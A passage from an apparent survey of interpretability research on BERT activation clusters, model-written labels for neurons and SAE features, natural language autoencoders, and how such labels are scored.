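The choice of words probably contributed too. Sajjad and colleagues tried a sample limited to words that occur two to ten times, much like the one in the BERT study, and noted that it had many proper nouns. Names tend to get labels such as "ice hockey" or "Germany". There were also no closed-class words, which tend to get grammatical labels.

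Even so, annotators found only 13% of clusters meaningless, while about 70% matched no part-of-speech tag, so the words in most of the unmatched clusters have something in common that a person can recognise. Some of these clusters combined several forms of verbs, or singular and plural nouns for food and plants, and one consisted of compound words. Others reflected associations that no standard tag records. BERT placed "housekeeping", in a sentence about welfare staff, in a cluster with "Moms", "Granny" and "Nanny", although nothing in the sentence indicated anyone's sex.

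Dalvi and colleagues expanded the annotated clusters into a larger dataset, BERT ConceptNet. They first tried assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest centre, but the clusters were too irregular in shape. They then trained a classifier on the annotated clusters. It reached 75% precision on held-out data, and they kept only the assignments it made with at least 97% confidence. The dataset has 997,195 word occurrences under the 174 labels, and the classifier labelled most of these occurrences.

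As a demonstration, they used the dataset to look for neurons associated with Muslim names. A classifier needed only 19 neurons to identify these names, compared with 74 for the general semantic tag "person". They take this as a sign that some neurons specialise in narrow concepts. It may also mean that a narrow group of names is easier to separate from other words than the broader "person" category is.

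### Other models and other layers

Sajjad and colleagues extended the test to all layers of seven models, including BERT, its successor RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-R. They counted a cluster as a match if it fit any category in a large pool, which also included word fragments, the dictionary-like database WordNet and LIWC, a set of word lists from psychology. By this generous standard, 47.2% of BERT's clusters matched a category. Across the seven models, the share ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R.

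Multilingual models such as XLM-R split words into many small pieces, and their lower layers often group words that share a piece. Up to 48% of a model's clusters matched a sequence of letters. XLM-R matched part-of-speech tags more often than BERT (24% against 13%), but that accounts for only part of its lead, so it would be wrong to conclude that its clusters are mostly grammatical.

The 13% for BERT is much lower than the original 30%, largely because it is an average over layers. In most of the seven models, lower layers grouped words by shared letters and dictionary meaning, while matches with grammatical tags peaked around layers 8 to 10. The two studies also sampled words differently. Merging the part-of-speech tags raised BERT's average to 42%.

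Sajjad and colleagues also counted how many tags it takes to cover 90% of a cluster. For BERT, one tag is enough for 13% of clusters, two for another 11% and three for another 14%. Only in the two multilingual models do three or fewer tags cover a majority of clusters, although they write that combinations of three categories explain a majority in general. Allowing three tags is also lenient, because a cluster of singular nouns, plural nouns and adjectives would pass even though those tags would do little to explain why those particular words belong together.

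### The effect of fine-tuning

In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) clustered the activations of three models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Before fine-tuning, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer of BERT matched a part-of-speech tag. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the figure reached about 84% in the upper layers. When BERT was instead fine-tuned to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, the figure fell below 5% in the final layers, although lower layers kept many of their grammatical clusters.

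In the upper layers of the sentiment model, new clusters took their place, many consisting almost entirely of words from either positive or negative reviews. The original model had no such clusters. When Durrani and colleagues put a word from one of the most strongly negative clusters in front of a positive sentence, BERT's prediction changed a little over 40% of the time. This links the clusters to the model's behaviour only loosely, because the test adds a word to the text without changing the cluster itself. The researchers found no comparable clusters in models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. That task depends on how two sentences relate, which clusters of single words are poorly suited to show.

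The highest published match rates also come from fine-tuned models. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) report that 87% of last-layer clusters in BERT, 83% in RoBERTa and 86% in XLM-R match a part-of-speech tag. All three models had been fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging with the Penn Treebank, so these figures do not show that language models in general arrange words mainly by grammar. Yu and colleagues chose this task to check their clustering method because they could predict what the clusters should look like. Many of the remaining clusters combined related words with different tags, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish".

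Fine-tuning on tagging trains a model to separate words by tag, so the tag unsurprisingly comes to dominate the clusters. The results show that clustering can recover grammatical categories when they are prominent, but not how prominent those categories are in a model trained only to predict text.

### The same model with different methods

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared clustering algorithms on the same model and text. They used a BERT model fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging, 245,000 tokens and 600 clusters, and counted a cluster as a match if at least 95% of its words shared a tag. Repeated merging gave a match rate of 47.8%, and K-Means gave 60.2%. K-Means starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. It needs so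 much less memory than repeated merging that they could run it on all 906,000 tokens, which raised the match rate to 68.3%.

| Study | Model and layer | Clustering | Threshold | Part-of-speech match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | BERT, last layer | Merging, 1,000 clusters | 90% | 30% |
| Sajjad and colleagues | BERT, average over layers | Merging, 1,000 clusters | 90% | 13% |
| Durrani and colleagues | BERT, best layer | Merging, 600 clusters | 95% | 23% |
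| Durrani and colleagues | BERT tuned on tagging, upper layers | Merging, 600 clusters | 95% | About 84% |
| Yu and colleagues | BERT tuned on tagging, last layer | Merging, 600 clusters | 90% | 87% |
| Hawasly and colleagues | BERT tuned on tagging, last layer | Merging, 600 clusters | 95% | 47.8% |
| Hawasly and colleagues | BERT tuned on tagging, last layer | K-Means, 600 clusters, same tokens | 95% | 60.2% |

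The gap between 84% and 47.8% is surprising because both figures come from BERT models fine-tuned on the same kind of task, with the same clustering algorithm, number of clusters and threshold, and the two papers share an author. Differences in the words sampled may explain it. Whatever the cause, these percentages depend on the details of each study as well as on BERT.

Even the ranking of the tag sets differs between studies. In the original BERT study, parts of speech matched far more clusters than phrase chunks did. Durrani and colleagues clustered film reviews instead of news, and across the layers of the original BERT they found more matches for phrase chunks (27.3%) than for parts of speech (17.6%).

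The exact threshold seems to matter less, at least for models of computer code. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* compares 350 clusters from CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on programs, with tags from the programs' syntax trees. At a threshold of 85%, 332 clusters match, and at 95%, 314 match.

The number of clusters is a more serious concern. Sajjad and colleagues warn that very small clusters match too easily. A cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective", but that is little evidence that the model groups adjectives. They repeated their analysis with 600 clusters and found much the same trends across layers, which supports the trends more than the percentages themselves.

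Removing common words can also hide grammatical categories. Hawasly and colleagues clustered vectors from layer 20 of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, first with all words and then without words that occurred fewer than five times or more than 1,000 times. The share of clusters that matched a part-of-speech tag fell from 27.5% to 22.2%. Coverage, the share of tags that at least one cluster matched, fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. Many of the most frequent English words belong to closed classes, such as determiners and prepositions, so removing them can leave few examples of those classes. The filter also halved the amount of data, which may have contributed to the drops.

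Hawasly et al. and Durrani et al. also ignored clusters with five or fewer distinct words. This is a reasonable guard against trivial matches like "good" and "great", but it would also exclude a cluster of "a", "an" and "the", which form a clear grammatical category.

### Grammar that clusters don't show

Whatever the clustering settings, a mismatch between a model's clusters and a linguistic taxonomy doesn't by itself show that the taxonomy fails. Clustering puts each token in exactly one group, based on the properties that account for most of the distance between vectors. Suppose one number in each vector is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, while several others range from −10 to 10 depending on the topic. The clusters will follow the topic, but a probe could still separate nouns from verbs perfectly by reading the one number.

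This may be why probing and clustering appear to give conflicting results for BERT. Tenney and colleagues found that probes could identify parts of speech from the earliest layers, whereas clusters match these tags best in the upper half of the network. Early layers can contain part-of-speech information that does not yet determine which words lie close together.

SAE features are less restrictive than clusters, because several can be active on the same token. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 parts of speech among the 131,072 features of an SAE trained on a late layer of Llama-3-8B. The SAE was trained without grammatical labels. For each part of speech, they trained a probe on the features and selected the most heavily weighted ones until at least one was active on 95% of the words with that tag. This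 gave 498 features. A classifier that used only these features tagged 87% of words correctly, compared with 88% for one that used all 131,072. When they replaced half of the 498 with random features, accuracy dropped to 69%.

No feature was exclusive to one tag, and the groups of features overlapped considerably. For example, features for adjectives were often active on nouns. A search for one feature per tag would have failed, even though the tags were easy to recover from groups of features.

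Closed-class words generally needed the smallest groups of features, so the BERT study may have discarded the words whose grammatical categories are easiest to find. Bondielli and colleagues caution that the small groups may reflect vocabulary more than grammar, since a feature that detects "the" already covers a large share of determiners. Word identity could explain more of their result than they suggest, because a probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no context, also reached 88%. The SAE features may therefore encode little more than each word's usual part of speech.

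The low match rates support only the claim that part-of-speech tags poorly describe which vectors lie close together in BERT. That is a good reason to look for other names for the clusters, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks grammatical categories or doesn't use them. The experiments that changed a verb's number by editing features suggest that the model has such categories and uses them.

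### Clusters in newer models

Recent work on clusters has moved away from matching them with tags, except in programming languages, where a parser can supply exact tags. In the CodeBERT study, 328 of 350 clusters match a syntax tag at the 90% threshold, a far higher rate than for English. But those clusters match only 36 tags, half of those available. Each tag has about nine clusters on average, and it can't explain how those clusters differ from one another. Fine-tuning has the same kind of effect as in English. Training the model to label syntax raised the share of available tags matched to 76%, and training it to detect compilation errors reduced it to 35%.

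*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for ordinary text that scales better than repeated merging. A small network maps each activation vector to the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and a second network is trained to rebuild the original vector from that entry. Tokens assigned to the same entry form a cluster. The method processed 500,000 vectors in about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while repeated merging used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets.

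They test the quality of a cluster mainly by removing its direction from the vector behind the model's answer and measuring how much the model's confidence changes. For Llama-2 on film reviews, the change was 0.060 with their method, 0.041 with repeated merging and 0.023 with K-Means. For RoBERTa, the three methods were nearly equal. K-Means matched grammatical tags best in most of Hawasly and colleagues' comparisons, so a method that does well on tags won't necessarily find the groups that most affect a model's answers.

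*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a describer model to name clusters of word pieces. The describer receives the pieces and the tokens that the studied model predicts will follow them. For late layers, the describer is prompted to weight those predictions heavily. A cluster's name can therefore reflect what the studied model is about to write, which a tag for the current word isn't meant to capture.

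## Can a language model name the groupings?

People labelled only a few hundred of BERT's clusters by hand, a small share of what clustering can produce from a single model. In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT to label 39,000 clusters from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, XLM-R and ALBERT, a lighter version of BERT, and published the collection as Transformers ConceptNet. Some of the clusters already had human labels, so ChatGPT's labels can be compared with people's.

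### Labels from a list of words

Mousi and colleagues took 25,000 distinct words from news text, each in ten contexts, and grouped them into 600 clusters per layer. For each cluster, they gave ChatGPT its words and asked for "a short and concise label". They left out the sentences the words came from to keep the prompts cheap, although the people who had labelled BERT's clusters had seen those sentences.

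Three evaluators then checked ChatGPT's labels for 269 clusters that people had already examined. This time the evaluators saw sample sentences along with the words.

| Question | Majority answers | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| If acceptable, is it precise? | 181 yes, 60 no | 0.34 |
| How does it compare with the human label? | 82 better, 121 equal, 58 worse, 8 without a majority | 0.56 |

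Kappa is 0 when evaluators agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. ChatGPT's labels were acceptable for 90.7% of the clusters, and about three quarters of the acceptable labels were precise. About two thirds of all 269 clusters therefore had a label that was acceptable and precise, though the evaluators often disagreed about precision.

The comparison with human labels probably wasn't blind. The human labels were codes such as "SEM:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", while ChatGPT wrote phrases such as "Terms related to ice hockey". Evaluators could easily have told the two apart, and some may have preferred ChatGPT's phrases because they read better.

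Missing context explains some of the 58 losses. ChatGPT labelled a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data", and one could say little more from a list of numbers alone. When Mousi and colleagues added ten sentences to the prompt, it answered "Cricket Scores". Adding sentences improved 11 of 40 such cases, but didn't help with a cluster that people had recognised as American rock bands and artists.

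### Insight or over-reading?

People had found 26 of the 269 clusters uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues report that ChatGPT labelled 21 of these accurately, which they attribute to the amount of text it was trained on. Their examples of its labels are "US State Abbreviations", "Motorsport Terminology" and "Education-related terms".

Recognizing the state abbreviations looks like real insight, because they are arbitrary pairs of letters to someone who doesn't know them, and anyone can check them against a list. "Education-related terms" is less convincing, because such a broad label can seem to fit a set of words when only some of them are related. The evaluators also saw the label together with the words, and a pattern is easier to see after someone has named it.

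A good check would be to give ChatGPT lists of random words and count how often it names a pattern anyway. Mousi and colleagues don't report one, but *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), a study of neurons, describes a similar experiment. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled groups of unrelated sentences in which random words were highlighted. The researchers measured how often a text written to fit the label activated the neuron more than an ordinary text did. A useless label would score 0.5. Labels for real groups averaged 0.65 and labels for random groups 0.54, about the same as labels borrowed from other neurons (0.52).

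So a describer can produce a label when there is nothing to describe, and ChatGPT's answers for the 26 difficult clusters are weak evidence of real groupings. The evaluators' approval is better evidence, but I would trust it most for labels like the state abbreviations, where the label is a narrow claim about every word.

### Why the labels lean towards meaning

Mousi and colleagues also compared the kinds of label that ChatGPT and people gave.

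| Kind of label | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 85.5% | 68.4% |
| Lexical (spelling, hyphens, capitals) | 1.1% | 16.7% |
| Morphological (including parts of speech) | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Syntactic | None | 2.2% |
| Uninterpretable | 3.3% | 9.7% |

ChatGPT's figures add up to only 92.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining 7.1%. Even so, the gap in lexical labels is too large to dismiss, especially since the human annotators had instructions to look for meaning first.

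ChatGPT labeled a cluster of words that begin sentences "Sports Terminology". No describer could reliably have found the right answer from a bare list of words, which doesn't show where each word stood in its sentence. ChatGPT labeled another cluster, of third-person singular present-tense verbs, "Actions/Events in News Articles", which describes the source of the words but not what they have in common. Missing information can't explain this error, because the verb endings were visible in the list. Mousi and colleagues blame their prompt, which tends to elicit similarities of meaning.

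Some of the differences between the human and ChatGPT labels aren't errors. For example, people labelled one cluster "hyphenated" and ChatGPT labelled it "Tennis Scores". Both labels can be true, but ChatGPT's applies to far fewer words.

Different prompts corrected many of the real errors. When Mousi and colleagues asked for a sequence of letters that the words share, ChatGPT corrected every faulty label in the clusters based on spelling. When they asked for a shared tag from the Penn Treebank, it replaced "Surnames with 'Mc' prefix", which was wrong for many of the names, with "proper nouns". But the researcher has to choose which kind of label to ask for, and the second prompt again limits the labels to a closed set of linguistic categories. Running all the prompts on every cluster would avoid that choice, but would leave several correct labels to choose from.

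### Labels that a filter blocks

In ten of the 58 cases where evaluators preferred the human label, ChatGPT gave no label because the words in the cluster had triggered a content filter. One of these clusters contained words about crime and assault. Mousi and colleagues also failed to get a label for racial slurs when they studied hate-speech detection.

Labelling failed for only ten of the 269 clusters, but all ten concern sensitive subjects. Someone studying a model's biases, or how a moderation model recognises abuse, could find labels missing from the clusters that matter most. The failures are also inconsistent, since other sensitive clusters did receive labels, such as "Violent Crimes" and "Islamic Extremism/Terrorism".

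Sending each distinct word once, instead of once per occurrence, prevented some of the failures, although repeated words generally produced better labels. Mousi and colleagues recommend a describer without the filter. Researchers can also run an open model themselves, such as Llama-3.1 70B, which two of the studies in Feldhus and Kopf's survey use. This avoids a provider's filter, but the model may still refuse some requests because of its training.

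### What researchers did with the labels

A labelled cluster can provide training data for a probe. Mousi and colleagues traced the words in a cluster back to their sentences and trained a linear classifier to recognise the concept. They could then probe for "Spanish Male Names", whereas a standard tag set has only "person". They took concepts from BERT's last layer and tested for them in all five models. The other four models provide a better test than BERT, where high accuracy is unsurprising because the concept began as a group of vectors that lie close together there.

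For Spanish male names, the probe was 96% accurate in ALBERT and 94% in XLNet. Its selectivity, the margin over a probe trained on random labels, was only 7 points in ALBERT but 37 in XLNet. The ALBERT probe could therefore be accurate mostly because it memorised words, which is easy when a concept covers few of them. This concept came from a BERT cluster with 63 distinct words.

The labels also allowed a finer search for neurons. Mousi and colleagues scored each neuron $n$ for a concept $C$ by

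$$R(n, C) = \mu(C) - \mu(\hat{C})$$

where $\mu(C)$ is the neuron's average activation on the concept's words and $\mu(\hat{C})$ is its average on a random set. They applied this to a BERT model fine-tuned on part-of-speech tagging, whose last layer had 17 clusters of adverbs. They then compared the ten highest-scoring neurons for each cluster with the ten for all adverbs together.

On average, the top ten neurons for each kind of adverb included 3.6 of the top ten for adverbs in general. Two random sets of ten from BERT's 768 neurons would share about 0.13, so the different kinds of adverb clearly have neurons in common. Still, most of the top ten for each kind are not in the general list. The overlap was 2.8 for nouns, 2.3 for numbers and 2.1 for adjectives. Fine-tuning on tagging probably increased these figures by rewarding the model for treating all adverbs alike.

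Judging by their names, several of the 17 adverb clusters contain the same kind of adverb. Six have labels about degree, intensity or extent. Similarly, ten of the 13 noun clusters are called "Nouns". ChatGPT could evidently give grammatical labels when the words had little else in common. But it labelled each cluster separately, so the task didn't require it to give different clusters different names.

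### From clusters to neurons and features

A cluster comes with a list of members, but a neuron or SAE feature has a value for every token, so researchers must first choose which texts to show the describer. Most later work follows the pattern set by *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL.

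*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure used by Bills and colleagues. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they selected the five excerpts containing the highest activations. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, along with some worked examples. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

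The format is hard to read because numbers interrupt the text at every token. Lee and colleagues tried simpler formats, such as the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most activating tokens. That format cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the describer, it also raised human ratings of the labels from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, the ratings were almost the same for every format.

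Even when averages are similar, the labels for a single neuron can differ greatly. On the study's web page, GPT-4 labels one neuron "words ending in 'amy'" when it sees the original format, but "adjectives related to texture" when it sees the text with the active tokens in brackets. Another neuron's label changes from "phrases implying successful achievement or performance" to "verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions". GPT-4 can thus give the same neuron a semantic or a grammatical label depending on how the evidence is laid out, so a count of "semantic" neurons based on such labels partly reflects the prompt.

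The procedure transfers easily to SAE features. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, puts brackets around the most active tokens instead of listing numbers. In its example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which the describer should label as idioms. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extends automated labelling to millions of features.

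Free text also has drawbacks. Feldhus and Kopf note that describers often write overly broad summaries and labels change with the prompt and the choice of describer. *Beyond Top Words* (2026), which uses SAE features to find topics in documents, warns that formatting patterns and pragmatic cues may be hard to express in a short semantic label.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) restricts the describer to a small formal language, with building blocks for linguistic and semantic patterns and modifiers that specify context, combine patterns or set quantities. The resulting labels were as accurate as free-text labels, and were shorter and more consistent. The language fixes the types of pattern but not their content, which makes it a compromise between a closed set and an open vocabulary.

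The basic procedure also explains only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does in response. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-2 work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same either way.

### More than one label per unit

A single label poorly describes a neuron that responds to several things. The PRISM method therefore samples 1,000 strongly activating excerpts instead of five, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gives it separate labels for quantities and time periods, for personal experiences and opinions, and for indefinite articles.

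Every unit gets five labels, and the researchers treat a unit as having one meaning if its labels resemble one another. In one such case, nearly all the labels mentioned units of time, and a human annotator who saw the same excerpts wrote "time measurements". For a more mixed neuron, the human wrote "separation" and "encryption", while the describer wrote about recollection and personal experiences. A single co-author did this comparison, for only six units.

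The best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.85 on the test described above, against 0.64 for the single label from Bills and colleagues' method. That comparison favours PRISM because it gets five attempts, and even for random groups the best of five labels scored 0.68. The average PRISM label scored 0.65, about the same as the single label, though the five together may cover more of what a neuron responds to.

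*NeuronScope* lets the number of labels vary. One model call writes a broad description of the activating texts, another breaks it into separate conditions, and a clustering step combines conditions that mean nearly the same thing. The method then rewrites each label over about five rounds, using feedback on how well the label predicts the neuron's activations. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10.

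The method found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These numbers depend on how finely the describer divides its description, so they don't directly contradict Cammarata's estimate that most neuron poles have one main function. Under the stricter standard in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its activation affects behaviour related to both concepts, and neither PRISM's nor NeuronScope's labels establish that it does.

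### Agents that test their own labels

A label based only on the texts that activate a neuron can miss the property the neuron responds to, because those texts often share several properties. An experimenter would test these properties separately by writing new texts that vary one at a time. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2023, when it asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and had it revise its labels after seeing how the neurons responded to them.

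*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates the whole cycle. For each proposed label, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the studied model. It then scores the label on seven measures, looks at the weakest results and proposes a revision.

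One SAE feature in a Gemma-2 model was first labeled as expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. After testing, every top-ranked label mentioned informal French. The first label had described the topic but missed the language, much as ChatGPT had missed the verb endings. Prompts on the same topic in English and French can expose such an error, but only if the agent tries varying the language. For another feature, the agent found no single best label among those about code, equations and medical research, and reported the feature as polysemantic.

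Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the describer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Up to four revised labels competed with one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, while GPT-4o mini's original labels came first more often than chance would predict. Testing five labels and keeping the best can still improve on accepting the first, but these figures don't show that the revisions were better on average than the originals.

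The agent in *From Input to Output* revises three linked descriptions: what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are related.

### Models that read activations directly

All these methods infer a label from texts. Another approach trains a language model to take an activation vector as input and describe it in words.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the oracle starts as a copy of the studied model and learns from questions with known answers, such as the contents of a hidden system prompt or the tokens that came before the activation. A researcher can then ask about anything, so neither the questions nor the answers are limited to a fixed vocabulary. But known answers for training are hardest to obtain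 for the internal states that researchers understand least. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), further training on activations from models with a hidden word can also give oracles blind spots for particular concepts instead of making them better at reading those concepts.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two models. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor, $AR$, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

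$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward to texts that lead to better reconstructions. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, English replaces an SAE's learned dictionary, so nobody has to label the entries afterwards.

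The error term does not require $z$ to be readable or true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the studied model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The finished explanations keep the style of those summaries, with short paragraphs under topic headings. The two models explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this initial training, and 60% to 80% after the full training.

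The explanations can reveal things that the output doesn't. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. In another test, Claude was writing a couplet, and the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The new ending followed the edit about half the time.

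Each of these explanations describes one activation at one token, whereas a label for a neuron or cluster is meant to apply wherever that unit is active. To get a category from the explanations, someone still has to decide which ones describe the same thing. The researchers did this for the language-switching cases by searching the explanations for language names.

The explanations also contain false claims. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such errors don't become less frequent with training. The objective plausibly explains this, since naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may bring the reconstruction almost as close as naming the right one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually correct even when the details are wrong, and that a claim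 is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

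## How can a model-written label be tested?

Researchers can test a label by checking when the unit activates. If the label "months of the year" is correct, the unit should activate on "March" but not on "marble". The tests differ mainly in which texts they use, and a label can pass one test and fail another.

Suppose a describer labels an SAE feature "months of the year", but the feature activates on months only in full dates, such as "3 March 2019", and occasionally on a weekday in a date. The label omits this restriction because all the texts given to the describer contained full dates.

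### One label, four tests

Bills and colleagues tested their GPT-2 labels by simulation. A second language model, the judge, reads the label and a text and predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | She | left | on | 3 | March | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Judge's prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

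The score is the correlation between the two rows, 0.95 here. If the sample also includes the sentence "It rains a lot in March", the judge again predicts 10 for "March", but the feature does not activate, and the correlation over both sentences drops to 0.60. So the score depends heavily on whether the sample includes a month outside a date.

Detection takes less compute, because the judge only decides whether a whole text activates the unit. Take ten texts that activate it and ten random texts that don't. With our label, the judge might accept nine of the activating texts, missing one with a weekday, and reject all ten of the others, because random texts rarely mention months. That gives an accuracy of 95%. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also introduced fuzzing, in which the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those are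 the tokens that activate the unit. A label that identifies the right words but leaves out their context, like ours, can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. The same paper has two other scores. One measures whether the label makes activating texts easier for a language model to predict. The other uses a small model to turn the label and those texts into vectors, and measures whether the vectors are similar.

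Purity is the share of activating texts that fit the label, and coverage is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Our label has a purity of 90%. To measure coverage, we need texts chosen to fit the label, whether or not they activate the feature. If we write 20 sentences that mention months, and only ten of them give the month as part of a full date, the feature activates on those ten, so coverage is 50%. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures something similar by generating texts that resemble those that activate a feature and counting how often the feature activates on them.

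Distractor texts make detection harder too. If all ten silent texts mention months outside dates, the judge wrongly accepts them all, and accuracy falls from 95% to 45%.

These tests leave the model alone, so they can't establish what the unit does. An ablation test subtracts the unit's contribution from the activation vector:

$$h' = h - z_i d_i$$

As Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, this keeps the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing $h$ with an edited reconstruction would also remove that part, and the researcher couldn't tell which change had altered the output. Suppose that after "signed on 3 March", ablating our feature lowers the probability of a year from 70% to 20%, while ablating an equally strong random feature lowers it only to 68%. Our feature clearly helps to produce the year, a role that its label doesn't mention.

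Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a feature's description and its causal role as separate claims. They count selected activating texts as weak evidence for a description, correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence, and success against close distractors and similar features as stronger evidence. A successful ablation supports a claim about the feature's causal role, but a label can describe the feature well without one.

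A feature can also have a clear effect on the model's output even though its input-side label scores poorly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but whose input-side label gets a detection score of only 0.6. The paper therefore proposes intervention scoring. A judge reads text that the model wrote with and without the intervention, and the score is how much more probable the altered text makes the label. Researchers should compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model produce repetitive text, which is easy to describe.

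### How far have scores risen?

In 2023, few labels did well even on simulation. According to Feldhus and Kopf, about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

Later studies mostly report average detection scores, where guessing gives 0.5. They also differ in which features or neurons they score. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) report scores for SAE features from the small open model Pythia-160M. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for features from Gemma-2-2B. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports scores for the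 neurons of an ordinary transformer and of one trained with a limit on how many neurons can be active at once.

| Study | Units | Test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | SAE features | Detection | 0.72 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | SAE features | Detection | 0.90 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | SAE features | Detection | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | SAE features | Simulation | 0.57 to 0.71 |
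| *Sparse Transformer* | Neurons, ordinary model | Detection | 0.57 |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Neurons, sparse model | Detection | 0.87 |

The simulation row is the closest comparison with 2023, when only a tiny fraction of labels reached 0.8, and an average near 0.6 is a real improvement. However, both the describers and the units they describe have changed since then. In *Sparse Transformer*, an ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored only 0.67, so most of the gain came from sparsity. The ordinary model's 0.57 is also hard to reconcile with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, although Cammarata separated the two poles and studied a different model.

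The gap between 0.90 and about 0.67 for SAE features is a reason not to compare scores across papers. Van der Ben and colleagues looked for the causes of such gaps by changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, on a scale from 0, where a feature's old score doesn't help predict its new one, to 1, where every feature keeps its score. When they drew a new random sample of activating texts, this measure was about zero for simulation and only 0.07 to 0.18 for detection. Changing the describer had less effect (0.75 to 0.85 for detection), as did rewording the label (0.82 to 0.93). Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed (0.24 to 0.27).

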